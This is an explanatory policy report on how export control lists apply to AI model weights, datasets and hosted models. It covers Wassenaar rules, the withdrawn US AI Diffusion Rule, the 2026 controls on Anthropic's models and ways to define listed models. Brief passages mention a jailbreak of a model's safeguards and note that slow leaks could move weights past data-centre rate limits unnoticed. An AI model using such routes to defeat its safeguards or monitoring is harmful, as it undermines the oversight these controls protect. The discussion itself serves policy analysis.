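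In January 2025 the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board started a temporary working group of 15 experts on AI. The group had to consider what AI newly makes possible, what tools the OPCW could use, how to govern them, and what signs might indicate misuse. According to the OPCW, one of the group's four subgroups worked on predicting, synthesising and producing chemicals. The others worked on protecting data and keeping it reliable, combining data from different sources, and simulation and training.

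The group published its final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2026. Only a state party can propose a new entry on the schedules, and none appears to have done so in response to the report by the end of November. By then the OPCW's budget crisis had left little money for new tools of any kind.

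## Whether lists can cover software, data and AI models

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the model on data. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run a copy. Control lists covered software and know-how long before such models existed, but their drafters were thinking of things like machine-tool programs and blueprints.

### Definitions, tests and exemptions

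Wassenaar's members define software as one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", such as a disk. They define technology as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". According to SIPRI, technology can be technical assistance or technical data, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals, and could conceivably include algorithms, training data and trained AI models.

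Most software and technology entries depend on a listed physical item. Software needs a licence if an entry describes it by its own technical parameters, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using a listed item. Technology needs one only if it is "required", meaning it is the part of the know-how that is peculiarly responsible for reaching the listed performance.

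Suppose a lathe needs an export licence if its repeatability is 0.9 micrometres or better. A method of correcting for heat that improves the lathe's repeatability from 1.2 to 0.8 micrometres would be "required" technology, but the drawings for its coolant tank would not. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's General Technology Note, the method stays controlled even if the buyer wants it for an unlisted machine.

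The lists exempt several kinds of information and software:

- anything in the public domain, meaning that it is available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (copyright doesn't count as a restriction)
- basic scientific research, meaning work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, with no specific practical aim
- the minimum information needed for a patent application
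- the minimum needed to install, run or repair an item that is unlisted or already licensed
- most software on general sale that customers can install themselves

Requiring a licence to export public information would achieve little, since a foreign buyer can get the information without the exporter's help. A university study of how neural networks learn would probably qualify for the research exemption, but the same group's work on improving a listed sensor might not, because it has a practical aim.

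The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules list only chemicals, but the treaty forbids its members from helping anyone "in any way" to make chemical weapons, which would include sending advice or software.

### Four cases

Missile makers and hospitals train their models with the same general learning algorithms, so these algorithms aren't peculiarly responsible for any listed performance. SIPRI concludes that they usually fail the "required" test, even when the finished model is controlled. Developers also tend to publish them, which would exempt them even if they passed.

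If a firm collects 200,000 infrared images and labels the tanks and lorries in them to train a missile's seeker to tell them apart, the dataset would probably count as technology required for a weapon. The firm would then need a licence to export it. The raw images might have served many purposes, but SIPRI points out that selecting and labelling data can reveal what somebody intends to do with it. Many arms makers prepare or commission their own data, which makes the purpose easier to establish. A set of road photographs sold off the shelf to carmakers would probably not be controlled, even if a missile maker bought a copy.

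When a provider offers a general-purpose model online, it keeps the weights on its own servers and customers abroad query the model from there. The model wasn't specially designed for a listed item, and the weights don't cross a border. A single answer might still be controlled technology if it gave unpublished know-how for a listed item. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this reading arguable under American law. Under that reading, a provider that answers millions of questions a day could export controlled know-how without noticing.

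If a developer posts a model's weights for anyone to download and copy, the public-domain exemption usually applies, however capable the model is, because the exemption depends on availability, not danger. It might not apply if the developer's terms forbid passing the file on, but a ban on certain uses probably would not affect it. If an arms firm trains the model further on its own infrared images and keeps the result private, the new weights could need an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American export regulations also exempt published software.

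### Why publication is final

Britain could revoke its 2012 fluoride licences for Syria because the exporter had not yet shipped anything. A company that hosts a model can also withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it took two models offline within hours. After publishing a model's weights, a developer can delete its own copy but not the copies on other people's computers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

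A government that wants to restrict open weights therefore has to require a license before they are published. The United States tried that with encryption software and lost to Daniel Bernstein in two courts. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless.

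In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence of added risk to justify restricting open-weight AI models, though it didn't rule out restrictions later. Models have become much more capable since then, so the evidence needs to be reassessed.

### What an audit can find

An intangible transfer may occur when an engineer emails a design file, a foreign colleague opens a shared folder or a consultant explains a method by telephone. Officials usually have to look for evidence of such transfers at the exporter's end.

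For the infrared training set, an auditor could check who had permission to open the folder, which accounts opened it and from which countries, and whether the firm held licences for those countries. Digital forensics can sometimes recover deleted files or show when somebody copied them. Auditors are much less likely to be able to reconstruct a conversation, or to learn from a log of file transfers what the recipient did with a file. Audits also work best on firms that keep good records. A small laboratory may keep none, and officials have little reason to visit it.

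The weights of a large model are easier to monitor than a design file because they take up so much space. An American rule of January 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), would have made use of this by requiring data centres abroad that stored listed weights to keep them on dedicated machines, log their use and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough for the weights to leak out within six months, the operator would have had to restrict it to a narrow, reviewed set of functions. For a one-terabyte model, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, far slower than home broadband, so a patient thief would not need to cause a noticeable surge in traffic.

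### The American entry for model weights

That rule, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was the first to put model weights on the American control list. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes the new entry, 4E091, which covered closed weights (those the developer keeps private) if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. One Nvidia H100 chip running at a realistic 400 trillion operations a second would take about 8,000 years to do that many, and 30,000 of them would take a little over three months.

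| Model | Licence needed to export the weights? |
|---|---|
| Closed, above 10²⁶ operations, more powerful than the best open model | Yes, with a presumption of refusal, but with an exception for companies from the United States and 18 partners |
| Closed, above 10²⁶ operations, less powerful than the best open model | No |
| Closed, at or below 10²⁶ operations | No |
| Open weights | No |

Under the rule in the second row, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg also describe, companies did not have to guard a model's weights when anyone could download better ones. A Chinese laboratory could therefore, in principle, free American models from control by publishing a stronger one.

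The rule extended to some weights produced abroad, if the data centre that trained them used listed American chips. It did not stop providers from offering models online. Its security guidelines exempted "intentional publication", so a company could be subject to strict rules for guarding its weights and still be free to publish them.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it, arguing that the rule would have stifled American innovation. It formally withdrew the rule on 19 November 2026. Because the Bureau never enforced the rule, the entry provides no evidence on whether listing model weights works.

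### What replaced it

On the day the Bureau announced the withdrawal, it issued guidance that relied on catch-all controls (Reed Smith, 2025), and it did not write another entry for weights. Chip exporters were to watch for customers who would use the chips to train models for weapons or military intelligence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the withdrawal left the underlying export control law intact and traces how officials then moved from controlling weights to controlling a model by name.

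On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could access its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department had often used such letters to stop particular chip sales to China. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

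The government said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that could help make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

They also left open whether using a hosted model legally counts as an export. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, it probably doesn't, because the user never sees the weights or source code. The Bureau itself had written in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it. Officials could answer that a rival can train its own model on the hosted model's answers, a method called distillation. But under American rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States isn't an export, even though a skilled engineer may be able to work back to its source code. In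 January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its supporters doubted the existing law was enough.

The government relented before any court settled the matter. On 26 June it let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Reddie (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government lifted the controls four days later, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

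In August the White House presented a voluntary scheme in which developers give a government centre 30 days of early access to a model to check it for cybersecurity risks. *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* (Park, 2026) criticises the scheme for covering only closed models.

The binding controls introduced in November concern chips. Exporters need the new licences for five countries with a high risk of diversion. They also need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will use advanced chips to supply significant computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which it did not consider the same kind of threat. The controls still don't require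 an official to decide whether any particular model is dangerous.

### Three ways to define a listed model

A government that tried again could define the models by capability. An entry might cover any model that reaches the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. This would target the danger directly, but capability has no agreed measure comparable to a lathe's repeatability. Test results depend on the testers' skill, and a user may later find a prompt that reveals capabilities the tests missed. In June the government and Anthropic couldn't agree on the significance of one jailbreak, so an ordinary exporter could hardly classify a model with confidence. SIPRI suggests using technical parameters to list narrower systems, such as facial recognition. This is more practical because testers can measure performance on a single task, but it leaves out general-purpose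 models.

Training computation is much easier to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only the main training run, so that nobody has to recalculate after every adjustment. The safety rules in California law, as published by CounselStack, use the 10²⁶ threshold but also count computation used in later fine-tuning.

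Any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. *Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that training computation grows about fourfold a year. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a systemic risk. That threshold applied to a handful of models when the law passed, but artificialintelligenceact.eu cites estimates that it will cover hundreds within a few years. The threshold can also miss dangerous models, because better training methods may let developers reach a dangerous capability with fewer operations. Governments had a similar problem with computers, and raised the threshold for them about 27-fold between 1996 and 2002. At fourfold a year, training computation grows that much in under two and a half years.

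The third option is to control end uses. SIPRI proposes that governments state which uses of AI should trigger a licence, perhaps including fully autonomous weapons, and extend military end-use controls to more high-risk buyers. Such a rule wouldn't burden ordinary customers or need a technical threshold. But it works only if the supplier knows how the product will be used, and someone who publishes a model's weights has no customer to question. Governments also have no common standard for which military uses of AI are unacceptable.

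The two measures, computation and capability, would work better together. Officials could use computation to choose which models to test, then base the licensing decision on the results. They would still have to decide how to test the models, but there would be far fewer of them. *Reforming Export Control Regimes* (Blumfelde, 2026) recommends adding regular reviews and structured consultation with outsiders to the existing regimes. These additions could help keep both measures current.

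### One model for every domain

Some uses of AI may be dangerous and others harmless, but a general-purpose model has no separate part for each. The same weights are used to answer a dairy's question about cleaning tanks and someone else's question about nerve agents. If a government lists the model, translation and homework help need a licence along with weapons advice, and if it doesn't, the weapons advice is uncontrolled too. On this argument, controlling AI domain by domain can't work because the model can't be divided that way. SIPRI accepts part of the argument, warning that controls on every widely useful model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

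The argument is persuasive about weights, but it would also rule out controls on glass-lined reactors, which serve many industries too. Governments control those by checking each buyer. A reactor maker rarely knows what its customer produces from day to day, but the provider of a hosted model can check each request, answering the dairy's question and refusing a dangerous one. The International Center for Law & Economics favours this approach, with controls on cloud services, identity checks and monitoring, over a focus on denying chips. However, jailbreaks can defeat the refusals, and the company may overrate its own safeguards.

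Governments can also control access by user, as the June letter on Mythos 5 did for trusted organisations. This requires providers to know who their users are. An order aimed at foreigners shut out everyone because there were no identity checks.

Hardware is the easiest part of AI to find, since a large training run needs thousands of chips in one or more data centres. But smugglers have already weakened hardware controls, which mostly affect future models. Chip controls can slow the training of later Chinese models, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out, but they can't stop a laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. Running a finished model also takes far less computing power than training it.

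Open-weight models are the hardest case for both control lists and provider checks, because a user who runs a model privately sends no requests to a provider and faces no identity check. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that closing down American open models would probably not slow China and would push users towards Chinese ones. According to Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. American officials have also considered acting against Chinese models, and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table". Sanctions might stop American companies from hosting a Chinese model, but they would not remove copies already downloaded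 elsewhere.
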